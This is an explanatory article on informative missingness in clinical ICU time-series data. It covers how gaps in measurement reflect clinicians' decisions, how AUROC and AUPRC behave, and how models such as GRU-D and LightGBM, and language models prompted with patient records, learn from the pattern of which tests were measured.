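# Informative missingness and the apparent performance of clinical time-series prediction models

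## Hospital time series, missing values and the AUROC

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will soon have an event such as death or the need for a ventilator. A time-series model bases this estimate on repeated measurements and can update it as new ones arrive, often every hour. Much of the research on time-series models uses records from intensive care units (ICUs), where staff monitor pulse, blood pressure and breathing closely and test blood often.

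These records have gaps because doctors and nurses decide what to measure and when, rather than following a protocol as they would in a planned study. They tend to order a test when they think they need the result, so a missing value may reflect how ill the patient looked at the time. *Informative missingness* is the absence of a value that carries information about the patient's condition or outcome. A model can use that information, which makes a good score on test data hard to interpret.

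### From bedside measurements to a grid

A raw hospital record is a list of timestamped entries. In an invented example, a patient arrives in the ICU at 08:00. Over the next six hours, staff enter seven heart rates, two temperatures and one result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The heart rates come at uneven intervals: 96 at 08:05, 100 at 08:40, 104 at 09:30 and so on. After 13:00 the patient is away for a scan and nobody enters anything.

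Most models need a table of fixed size, so the researcher cuts the stay into equal intervals, averages the readings that fall within each one, and leaves a cell empty where there are none. With one-hour intervals the ten measurements give this grid:

| | 08–09 | 09–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 | 12–13 | 13–14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 98 | 104 | 110 | 114 | 118 | – |
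| Temperature (°C) | 37.9 | – | – | – | 38.6 | – |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | – | – | 3.1 | – | – | – |

The *missingness level* is the share of cells that hold no value. Here it is 10 out of 18, or 56%.

That figure depends heavily on the time interval the researcher chooses for the grid. With three-hour intervals, the same patient has six cells and only the second lactate cell is empty, so the missingness level falls to 17%. The figure also depends on the *look-back window*, the stretch of past hours that a model uses to make a prediction. If the window is 48 hours long and the patient arrived six hours ago, the hourly grid has 144 cells, 136 of them are empty, and the missingness level is 94%.

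Published studies differ just as much. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, used hourly averages of 26 variables over a 48-hour window, or 1,248 cells per prediction. Every prediction in the test set had at least 55% of its values missing. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, studied children on ventilators and chose four-hour intervals, partly because a longer interval is more likely to contain at least one value. They gave the model the current interval and the two before it. Only 18.2% of their original data were missing, though their variables also differed.

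Researchers then usually fill some of the gaps. The most common method for time series is *carry-forward*, which fills a gap with the last value measured in the same patient. Sadanandan carried vital signs forward for up to four hours, lactate and blood gas results for up to six, and routine laboratory results for up to 24. Those rules fill eight of the invented patient's ten gaps, leaving only the two lactate cells before the first test empty. Carry-forward had the lowest error of the filling methods that Digitale and colleagues compared, and they point out that clinicians do much the same when they assume nothing has changed, or measure again if it matters. Anyone who reports a missingness level has to say whether they counted the gaps before or after this step.

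Vital signs and laboratory tests fill the grid at very different rates. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, explain that bedside staff enter most observations in a flowsheet, a table whose columns are usually hours. Staff therefore routinely record a heart rate in most hourly cells, but a lactate value appears only when someone orders the test.

Four public datasets recur in this field.

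- MIMIC-IV covers one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2022 and, by the count of Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, contains 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 patients.
- eICU, the database of Pollard and colleagues, has 200,859 stays from 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015.
- The PhysioNet 2012 challenge, a public competition, asked entrants to predict death in hospital from 12,000 ICU stays of at least 48 hours, which the organisers took from an earlier MIMIC release, as *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research* recounts.
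- The PhysioNet 2019 challenge was about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its data come as a ready-made hourly grid of eight vital signs and 26 laboratory variables for 40,336 patients, 2,932 of them with sepsis, according to *Self-attention with temporal prior*.

### Three ways to miss a lactate result

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability that a value is missing depends on. Here, R is the event that the lactate value is missing, X is everything the record contains, and L is the patient's actual lactate level.

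*Missing completely at random* means that the chance of a gap depends on neither X nor L, so P(R | X, L) = P(R). This would be the case, for example, if a laboratory technician sometimes forgot to enter a result and was equally likely to forget any patient's. The remaining results would then be a representative sample of all the results.

*Missing at random*, a confusing name, means that the chance of a gap depends only on things in the record: P(R | X, L) = P(R | X). Suppose the record holds every patient's blood pressure, and nurses decide whether to send a lactate based only on that pressure, testing most patients with low pressure and few with normal pressure. Untested patients will have lower lactate on average than tested patients. But among patients with the same pressure, the two groups have similar lactate, so a statistician can use the pressure to estimate the missing results.

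*Missing not at random* means that the chance of a gap still depends on L after accounting for X. For example, a doctor sees that a patient is alert and warm to the touch, expects a normal lactate and does not order the test. The doctor's impression is probably right, but it is not in the record. Patients who were tested can therefore differ in true lactate from untested patients with otherwise identical records.

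We cannot tell from the data alone which of the last two descriptions is correct, because that would require the missing values. Digitale and colleagues consider values in hospital records likely to be missing not at random. This is a problem for studies that estimate the effect of a treatment or a risk factor, because the resulting bias can be impossible to remove. But a prediction model is meant to forecast well, and a gap that depends on the patient's condition can improve the forecast.

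### Informative presence and informative observation

The three classes all assume that a missing value was meant to be collected, which fits hospital records badly. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates tests that were never ordered from results that were lost. When a technician forgets to enter a lactate result, the level was measured but not recorded. Nobody intended to collect a value if the doctor never ordered the test. The patient still had some lactate level, and a statistician may try to estimate it, but even a perfect estimate would leave out the fact that a clinician looked at this patient and saw no need for the test.

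Sisk and colleagues define two properties of such records. *Informative presence* holds when the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carries information about that patient's health. They give the example of two people, one whose blood pressure was measured only once, at its highest, and another whose blood pressure stayed normal and was never measured. *Informative observation* holds when the timing, frequency or intensity of measurement carries information about how the patient's health is changing over time. In their example from MIMIC, one ICU patient has far more blood glucose results than another, and also has higher and much more variable glucose.

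Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives an example from general practice in which many patients have no cholesterol result on file, probably because their doctor already thought their risk of heart disease was low. A missing result may then be associated with a better outlook than any measured value, even a low one. Sicker patients can also have much more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

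Treatment also affects when measurements are taken. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, plot the stay of one patient who came to the ICU after a cardiac arrest. The temperature readings are close together at the start because staff were deliberately controlling the patient's temperature. Someone who saw only the times of those readings could make a fair guess at what was happening. Those times are part of the *measurement pattern*, which is the record of which variables were measured, when and how often, without the values.

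### How the AUROC scores a model

Researchers usually summarise how well a model ranks patients with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of patients with the event whom the model flags against the share of patients without it whom the model flags, at every alarm threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the area as the proportion of pairs, each with one patient who had the event and one who did not, in which the model gives the patient with the event the higher risk. A tie counts half. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart gets 0.5, and one that orders every pair correctly gets 1.

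Five patients are enough to do it by hand. Two of them later had the event.

| Patient | Model's score | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | yes |
| B | 0.60 | no |
| C | 0.40 | yes |
| D | 0.40 | no |
| E | 0.10 | no |

Two patients with the event and three without make six pairs. A scores higher than B, D and E, which gives 3 points. C scores lower than B (0), ties with D (½) and scores higher than E (1), which gives 1½. The AUROC is 4½ ÷ 6 = 0.75.

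The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model divided every score by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.75, although patient A's predicted risk would fall from 80% to 0.8%. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed proportions. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a risk of 10% should have the event. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

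The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the other common summary. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. A common way to approximate the area is to lower the threshold step by step and average the precision, weighting each step by the recall it adds. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 flags only A, who has the event, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. At 0.40, the model flags four patients, including both who have the event, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. Each step adds 0.5 to recall, so the weighted average is 0.75, which happens to equal the AUROC. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC equal to the event rate, which is 40% here.

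Replacing each of the three patients without the event with ten identical copies lowers the event rate from 40% to about 6%. There are now 60 pairs instead of six and 45 points instead of 4½, so the AUROC is still 0.75. The AUPRC, which here is the average of the precision at A and at C, falls from 0.75 to 0.55. A is still the only patient at 0.80, but by the time the threshold reaches C the model has flagged 22 patients, of whom two have the event, so precision there is 0.09.

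McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general result. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen patient with the event, and FPR(t) the share of patients without the event who score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(no event) × E[FPR(t) ÷ P(score > t)]

where E is the average over patients with the event. The event rate appears nowhere in the first line. In the second it enters directly, through P(no event), and again through the share of all patients who score above t.

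Many machine-learning papers recommend the AUPRC whenever events are rare, because they say the AUROC makes a model look better than it is. McDermott and colleagues reject this, and show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour improvements in subgroups where the event is common over improvements in subgroups where it is rare. Van Calster and colleagues also do not consider the AUROC misleading, though they do not think it is enough by itself. The version of their guidance published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the AUROC among the essential measures, together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

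The condition "change nothing else" requires the spread of scores to stay the same both among patients with the event and among those without it. Real groups of patients with different event rates nearly always differ in other ways too, so their AUROCs can differ a good deal, but the event rate by itself cannot be the reason. A likelier reason is *case mix*, the make-up of the group and above all how widely the patients' true risks are spread. The AUROC gives every pair the same weight. Telling a patient in shock from one who is about to go home counts as much as telling apart two patients who look alike, so a test group with many easy pairs produces a high AUROC even for a modest model.

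If a model reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on hourly ICU records in which most cells are empty, how much of that figure comes from the patients' physiology, how much from the staff's decisions about what to measure, and how much from the make-up of the test group?

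## What decides which values get measured

Sicker patients' records can be denser or sparser than those of healthier patients, depending on why the gaps arose. Some causes of gaps are closely related to *acuity*, which is how severely ill a patient is at a given time, while others come from the hospital's routine or from how a researcher builds the grid.

### Tests ordered on suspicion

Clinicians order more tests when they suspect illness, so sick patients' records are denser. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how informative the orders alone are about survival. They studied all 669,452 patients, including outpatients, treated at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006, and checked whether the hospitals' records listed each one as alive three years after that year ended. They examined 272 common laboratory tests separately.

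In their first experiment, they ignored each test's result and timing, and predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race and whether the record contained the test at all. After correction for 272 comparisons, the presence of the test helped predict survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests showed some of the strongest links. Patients who had any of the other 22 were less likely to die. These include cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, and people who come in for a check-up are usually well. So even within one dataset, the meaning of a missing result depends on the test.

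The second experiment compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. For each test, Agniel and colleagues picked one result per patient at random, along with the previous result if there was one. One model used the values and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. The other used the hour of the day, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. They could compare the models using pairs of consecutive results for 210 tests. For 36 of these, neither model predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 (68%) of the remaining 174. The best single predictor was the time between two tests for 76 of the 210 tests, the result for 56 and the hour of the day for 47. For 127 tests, a model with both timing and results was better than a model with either alone.

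For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely see healthy people at 4 am, so having the test at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result in the afternoon. Survival differed even more with the interval between tests. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

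These figures probably overstate how informative test timing is in intensive care. The Boston cohort mixes inpatients with outpatients, so a 4 am test partly shows that the patient was in hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that clinical setting explained only some of the link between hour and survival. In an ICU everyone is an inpatient, and a blood sample before dawn may be routine. The models were also deliberately simple, and one that included diagnoses and drugs would gain less from knowing the hour of the test.

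Sicker patients get more measurements within intensive care too. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, studied the first 24 hours of 24,517 ICU stays in MIMIC-III, an earlier release from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV. Staff took measurements more often from patients with higher SOFA scores, which add up how badly several organ systems are failing. Some measurements are so invasive that only very ill patients have them. In eICU, according to Pollard and colleagues' figures, bedside monitors recorded the pressure inside the skull in only 0.81% of patients, but for an average of about 134 hours each, compared with about 63 hours for heart rate.

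A denser record can also be associated with a higher risk of death simply because patients are checked more often early in their stay. *Frequency of Vital Signs Monitoring and its Association with Mortality among Adults* found that, on a general ward in Uganda, each extra daily blood pressure check was associated with 2.5 times the odds of death among patients with severe sepsis, after adjustment for HIV, anaemia and severity. The nurses may have noticed something that the severity score missed. But most patients had at least two checks in their first 24 hours, and the median over the whole stay was only 1.1 a day, so someone who died early would have had a high daily average even if the nurses monitored everyone alike.

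### Schedules, nights and staffing

A fixed schedule, such as the hourly charting of vital signs in an ICU, makes patients look alike. *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density* counted an average of 28.0 heart rate records per 24 hours in MIMIC-IV, and half of the stays had between 24 and 29. With so little variation, the count can reveal little about acuity. Laboratory tests leave much more room for a doctor's judgement, as the rates in *DRIFT* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts vital signs and laboratory values in MIMIC-IV, suggest:

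| Variable | Hours with a new value | Hours with only an earlier value | Hours with no value yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Mean blood pressure | 86.1% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Temperature | 27.5% | 69.2% | 3.3% |
| Potassium | 7.5% | 82.7% | 9.8% |
| Lactate | 3.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Albumin | 1.1% | 29.7% | 69.3% |

Routine blood tests include potassium, so most patients soon have a value, but in half of all patient-hours nobody had yet measured lactate. Lactate testing is probably more common across the whole ICU, because the study excluded more than 14,000 stays in which the patient received drugs to raise blood pressure within the first six hours. Doctors are especially likely to want a lactate measurement for these patients.

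On general wards, the measurement schedule often depends on acuity. NEWS2, a British early warning score based on vital signs, recommends more frequent checks as the score rises, so wards that follow it measure sicker patients more often. But *Setting the Next Vital Sign Observation Interval as a Learning Objective* notes that practice often departs from the protocol just as risk increases, partly because of workload. *Description of vital signs data measurement frequency in a medical/surgical unit* (Ghosh, Eshelman and colleagues, 2017) also gives staffing and acuity as reasons why the actual frequency differs from the planned one.

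Ward staff take fewer vital signs at night. *Relationships between healthcare staff characteristics and the conduct of vital signs observations* gives lower staffing and the harm of waking patients as reasons, and the two affect a model differently. If a nurse lets a stable patient sleep, the gap is a sign of health, and a reading at 3 am suggests that someone was worried. If the nurse has too many patients, the gap is weak evidence about any one patient's health, though it may be a bad sign if staff are short of time because several patients are very ill. Missed checks are common. According to *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, 27% of nursing staff in a European survey reported missing at least some necessary patient surveillance.

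### Short stays, early death and withdrawal of treatment

A patient whose ICU stay lasts ten hours has few measurements, whether the patient recovered or died. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded 34,224 of 65,366 first ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, nearly all because they lasted less than 48 hours. In 31,292 of the excluded stays (91%), the patient left the ICU and was later discharged from the hospital alive. Another 1,994 patients died in the ICU, and 926 left the ICU but died later in the hospital.

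So about 8.5% of the excluded patients died in hospital. In the MIMIC-IV cohort used in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026), 13.7% of patients who stayed at least 48 hours died in hospital. The cohorts cover different years, but the comparison suggests that patients with short records are usually healthier. However, the short stays also include the quickest deaths. Excluding them removes every event from a study of ICU death within two days of admission, but fewer than half of the events from a study of death at any time.

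Over months and years, the number of measurements also depends on how long a patient survives. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes how doctors test patients with advanced disease more often, but patients who live longer have more time to be tested. A record with few tests can therefore belong to someone who was doing well or to someone who died soon after diagnosis.

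Withdrawing active treatment can reverse the pattern within a single stay. When doctors and the family agree to stop life support and keep a patient comfortable, staff usually stop drawing blood and take fewer vital signs, because the results would no longer change the patient's care. A record that was dense during the crisis then becomes sparse in the hours before an expected death. A model could learn to rank these patients correctly from the missing measurements, but its predictions would reflect a decision the doctors had already made.

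### Access to care and differences between hospitals

Where staff and equipment are scarce, very sick patients can have almost empty records, so a missing value does not show that the patient looked well. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* reviewed the records of 405 patients in Kenya over the 24 hours before they deteriorated or died. Respiratory rate was missing from 70% of the records, oxygen saturation from 29% and level of consciousness from 88%. Only five patients had a respiratory rate recorded at all six time points.

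If someone pooled records from such hospitals with those from a Boston ICU, the sparse records would mostly come from the poorer hospitals. If patients there were also more likely to die, missing values would be associated with death in the pooled data, even if nurses in every hospital measured their sickest patients most. In the Ugandan ward, patients who died were checked more often than those who lived, yet a typical patient had about one blood pressure reading a day. Shi and colleagues report more than 30 in the first 24 hours of an ICU stay.

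Monitoring can also differ within one hospital between patients who are equally ill. After adjusting for severity and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues estimated 34.2 blood pressure readings in the first 24 hours for white patients, 32.8 for Black patients and 32.4 for Hispanic patients. The gap is only about 5%, and its cause can't be determined from the records. Age mattered more, with 12.2 temperature readings for patients over 65 and 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. The older patients had fewer laboratory tests, however, so a count of vital signs would rank the same patients differently than a count of blood tests.

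Hospitals also differ in which records they store. A bedside monitor can save a heart rate automatically every few minutes, while a nurse has to decide to chart one and take the time to do it. In eICU, which holds both kinds of record, *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation* counted an average of 273.5 heart rate records per 24 hours from monitors and 34.9 from nurses' charts. Across 117,572 stays with both sources, the two counts were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.024). The study also marked roughly the sparsest tenth of stays by each count. Of the stays marked sparse by monitor records, 10.6% were also marked sparse by nurses' records, compared with 10.5% expected by chance. Whether a patient counts as "sparsely monitored" may therefore depend on which database table the researcher uses.

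### Gaps made by data processing

The look-back window creates the largest artificial gaps. Suppose a model looks back over W hours, the patient arrived t hours ago, and the record starts at ICU admission. If t is less than W, only a fraction t ÷ W of the grid covers time when the patient was there. Let f be the share of cells with a value within those hours. Then

missingness level = 1 − (t ÷ W) × f

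At hour 6 of a 48-hour window, t ÷ W is 0.125, so the grid would be 87.5% empty even if staff measured every variable every hour (f = 1). Sadanandan set up the windows this way for the model, discussed later, that scored higher on sparser records.

The figures in *DRIFT* show what to expect with more realistic values of f. Averaged over its 27 variables, 28% of the hourly cells have a new measurement, and 86% have a value once carry-forward has filled every gap that follows a measurement. Holding those averages constant through the stay gives these missingness levels for a 48-hour window:

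| Hours since admission | Every cell measured | Typical ICU record, unfilled | Typical ICU record, after carry-forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 88% | 97% | 89% |
| 12 | 75% | 93% | 78% |
| 24 | 50% | 86% | 57% |
| 36 | 25% | 79% | 35% |
| 48 | 0% | 72% | 14% |

At hour 6, missingness can range only from 87.5% for a perfectly monitored patient to 100% for one who has never been measured. Just staying in the ICU until hour 48 lowers a typical record's missingness by 25 percentage points before filling and by about 75 after it. When a test set mixes predictions from different hours, missingness therefore partly reflects the hour of prediction, and after carry-forward it mostly does. If deterioration is more common early in a stay, sparse records will contain more events even if doctors never ordered tests on suspicion. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the cells between admission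 and the time of prediction.

Bin width determines which differences in monitoring remain visible. With hourly bins, a nurse who checks blood pressure every 15 minutes during a crisis fills one cell per hour, the same as a nurse who checks a stable patient hourly, so the data hide the extra attention the sick patient received. Five-minute bins would show it, but hourly charting would then fill only about a tenth of the cells, and a hospital that stores monitor data would look far more thorough than one that does not.

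Carry-forward limits have a similar effect. If a laboratory value is carried forward for 24 hours, one routine morning test fills the row for the day, and a patient tested once has as full a row as a patient tested six times. With a short limit, the row stays full only if doctors keep ordering the test, which they do mainly for patients who worry them. The choice of limit can greatly change how much is missing. In *DRIFT*, which set no time limit, half of the lactate cells have no value after filling, and the median age of the carried values is 13 hours. A six-hour limit like Sadanandan's would empty more than half of the carried cells, leaving at least 73% of the lactate row blank.

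Exclusion rules then determine which patients remain. Sadanandan kept stays of at least 24 hours with a vital sign in the first six, and dropped patients who died within six hours or had no vital signs or laboratory values on record. This reduced 94,459 stays to 74,822 and removed many of the sparsest records, including those of some patients who died soonest. Requiring particular tests instead favors sicker patients. In *COMBIO* (2026), a study of risk formulas built from routine blood tests, mortality was 6.5% among test-set admissions with albumin and the other required results, compared with 2.4% among all 434,542 admissions in the source data. Most patients without those results lacked them because their doctors had seen no need for the tests.

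Seemingly harmless rules for selecting patients can also greatly change who is included in a study. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, applied every combination of 16 simple completeness checks to the records of 12 million patients. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one recorded medication. In a separate insurance database, most of the checks selected older people and more women, and some excluded many people whose data were complete.

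### The direction depends on the dataset

Two studies of the same Boston hospital found opposite associations between measurement density and patient risk. Shi and colleagues counted measurements in the first 24 hours and found denser records for sicker patients. Sadanandan measured the share of empty cells in 48-hour windows taken at many different hours of the stay, and found more than twice the event rate in the sparser windows. Both results can be correct, because only the fixed 24-hour period holds time in hospital constant.

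Missing values can therefore indicate either higher or lower acuity, and researchers have to check which applies in each dataset. The simplest check is to compare event rates between patients with sparse and dense records at the same hour of their stay, before filling any gaps and separately for vital signs and laboratory tests. If the difference shrinks or reverses when the hour is held constant, much of the apparent link between missingness and acuity came from how long patients had been in their stay.

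## How models predict from the pattern of measurement

A model can learn from its training data whether missing values indicate higher or lower acuity at a particular hospital. If the inputs reveal which values were missing, training gives the missingness whatever weight best predicts the outcome in that data. The inputs usually reveal this even when the researcher has filled every gap and wanted the model to use only the patient's physiology.

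### The routes into the model

The invented patient in the first grid had one lactate result in six hours. That row can reach a model in several forms:

| | 08–09 | 09–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 | 12–13 | 13–14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded value (mmol/L) | – | – | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Missingness indicator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours since last result | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
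| Number of results so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaps filled with zero | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaps filled by carry-forward | – | – | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A *missingness indicator* is an extra input that is 1 when the value is missing and 0 when it is present. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the researcher fills the gaps with zero, and the model learns a weight of 0.5 per mmol/L for lactate and 0.2 for the indicator. A missing result then adds 0.2 to the sum, the same as a measured lactate of 0.4 mmol/L, which is lower than almost any real result. Learning the indicator's weight therefore amounts to learning a fill value. If doctors skip the test mainly in patients who look well, the best fill value can be lower than any value the laboratory reports, as in Groenwold's cholesterol example.

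A model can use the time since the last result to give an old result less weight. It can also learn that a quick repeat means a doctor was worried. In the Boston records that Agniel and colleagues studied, the time between tests often predicted survival better than the result did.

Counts can show extra attention within an hour, which the hourly grid and the indicator both hide.

The last two rows of the table contain no input meant to describe the gaps, but a model can still find them. No living patient has a lactate of zero, so if the gaps are filled with zeros, any model that can learn a threshold can separate the filled cells from the measured ones. The same is true of −999, which some researchers write into empty cells. Filling with the average hides the gaps better, though often not completely. If the average potassium in the training data is 4.1372 and the laboratory reports one decimal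 place, 4.1372 appears only in filled cells. A decision tree can isolate it with two thresholds, one just below and one just above. Logistic regression without a missingness indicator cannot, because it gives a filled cell the same contribution as a real result of that size.

When the last reading is carried forward to fill a gap, the gap appears as a run of repeated values. A real heart rate rarely stays at exactly 118 for four hours, so a flat stretch suggests that nobody entered a new reading. A model can detect this only if its input covers several hours or includes the change from one hour to the next. If the input contains only the current hour's value, a new reading of 3.1 looks the same as one carried forward for three hours.

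Recent models often use the pattern of measurement in several ways. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that forecasts laboratory values. It receives a grid of values with zeros in the gaps, a second grid that marks which cells hold a measurement, the time since each test was last done, and the number of results so far. Part of the network searches the second grid for local patterns, such as a burst of repeated tests.

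### How GRU-D lets old values fade

The idea of giving a neural network the gaps in a clinical time series as inputs goes back to Lipton and colleagues (2016) and to the GRU-D model of Che and colleagues (2018). Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, credit both papers with showing that indicators of missing tests improve the predictions of recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads the record one interval at a time and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, at each step. GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, and D stands for decay.

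GRU-D's starting point is that a measurement becomes less relevant as it ages. For each variable, let δ be the time since the last measurement, x_last the value measured then, and x_mean the variable's average in the training data. Let m be 1 if there is a new value x in the current interval and 0 if there is none. The model computes a decay factor γ and uses it to fill the gap:

γ = exp(−max(0, w × δ + b))

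x̂ = m × x + (1 − m) × [γ × x_last + (1 − γ) × x_mean]

Training fits w and b separately for each variable. The max(0, …) term keeps γ between 0 and 1. When there is a new value, m is 1 and the second part of the equation is zero, so the model uses the measurement as it is. Without a new value, the estimate starts near the last value and moves towards the average as the gap grows.

For the lactate of 3.1, with an invented training average of 1.8, w = 0.2 per hour and b = 0, γ is 0.82 after one hour and the model uses 2.9. After three hours γ is 0.55 and the model uses 2.5. After a day γ is 0.01, and the estimate is practically the average. If the model learned values of zero for w and b, γ would stay at 1 and GRU-D would carry the last value forward. If w were very large, the model would fill every gap with the average. It can therefore learn a different balance between the last value and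 the average for potassium than for temperature.

A second set of decay factors, which the model computes in the same way from the gaps in all the variables, shrinks the hidden state before each update:

h ← γ_h × h

GRU-D reduces its hidden state, the summary of the patient's record so far, when variables have gone unmeasured for some time. It also takes m, which marks the variables measured at each time step, as an input.

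Training can fit the decay to doctors' behaviour just as well as to physiology, in which a disturbed value drifts back to normal. If doctors stop testing lactate once a patient improves, a long gap suggests recovery, and pulling the estimate down improves the prediction whether or not lactate falls at that rate. The training average also depends on doctors' behaviour. It includes only patients whom someone chose to test, so it is probably too high for patients who never had the test. The network can correct for this because m is one of its inputs.

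### Why leaving out the indicators is not enough

A researcher who wants a model to rely on physiology might delete the indicators, counts and times. The fill values can still reveal which values were missing, as the lactate row shows. Leaving the cells empty does not help either, because some popular models accept empty cells and can learn from them. LightGBM, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, learns at each split which branch to send missing values down, so it can use missingness without a separate indicator.

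Deleting the indicators for a few suspicious tests achieves even less, because doctors order tests in groups. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues examined the daily indicators for 36 laboratory tests and found seven groups within which the indicators had correlations of at least 0.95. One group contained bilirubin and three liver enzymes, and another contained the three results from a blood gas sample. Deleting the bilirubin indicator but keeping one for a liver enzyme therefore removes almost no information.

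Statistical imputation, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, makes filled-in values harder to recognise. But a good estimate for an untested patient uses the same record that shows how staff treated that patient, and the estimates often vary less than real results. Researchers can also remove the pattern by discarding patients with gaps, but this changes who is in the study.

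### Language models and incomplete records

The models described so far learn what a gap means from thousands of records with known outcomes. A large language model not trained on the hospital's data must rely on what it learned from text, for instance that doctors order a lactate test when they suspect shock. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether this knowledge is enough.

Researchers gave ten language models, including GPT-5 and several open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, the latest results of up to 29 laboratory tests for each of 5,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. The models estimated, 48 hours after admission, the probability of death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, or readmission within 30 days. Each model answered under four conditions. The prompt either left out the missing tests or listed them as not measured, with or without an instruction to reason about why tests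 might be missing.

Logistic regression trained on the same patients had better AUROCs and better calibration with missingness indicators than without them, so the gaps contained useful information. The language models used this information unevenly. With GPT-OSS 20B, every way of drawing attention to the gaps improved its predictions of long stays and worsened its predictions of death. The calibration error of Qwen 3 14B rose by more than half when the prompt told it to consider the gaps. Results were similarly mixed on a second dataset, from Columbia University's medical centre.

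In theory, an ideal predictor never does worse with more information. Kobayashi and colleagues split the change in a model's error into the ideal predictor's gain and the change in how far the model falls short of that ideal. The shortfall can grow by more than the gain if the model has learned the wrong meaning for a gap in measurement, or fails to apply what it has learned.

They suggest that larger models benefit more, but the evidence is weak because none of the estimated effects of size was statistically significant. Larger models tended to gain more in calibration, but in all three tasks the instruction to reason about gaps helped their AUROC less than it helped that of smaller models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle gaps better. Leaving missing tests out of the prompt, which is common practice, still shows which tests nobody ordered, for example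 when one patient's list has 12 results and other patients' lists have 29.

### Predicting outcomes without any results

A *value-free baseline* is a model that receives only the measurement pattern and the time in hospital. Its AUROC shows how well patients can be ranked without any clinical values.

From MIMIC-III data, Sharafoddini and colleagues extracted only whether a patient had each of 36 laboratory tests at least once on each of the first three days in the ICU. The first-day data covered 32,618 patients, of whom 15% died within 30 days of discharge, by the study's definition. Logistic regression on these indicators alone reached an AUROC of 0.68 for this outcome. Averaged over the days, outcomes and types of model, the AUROC was 0.60 for the indicators, 0.64 for SAPS-II (a standard severity score that uses age, vital signs, laboratory values and chronic disease) and 0.73 for the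 two together. The indicators therefore held information that the severity score lacked.

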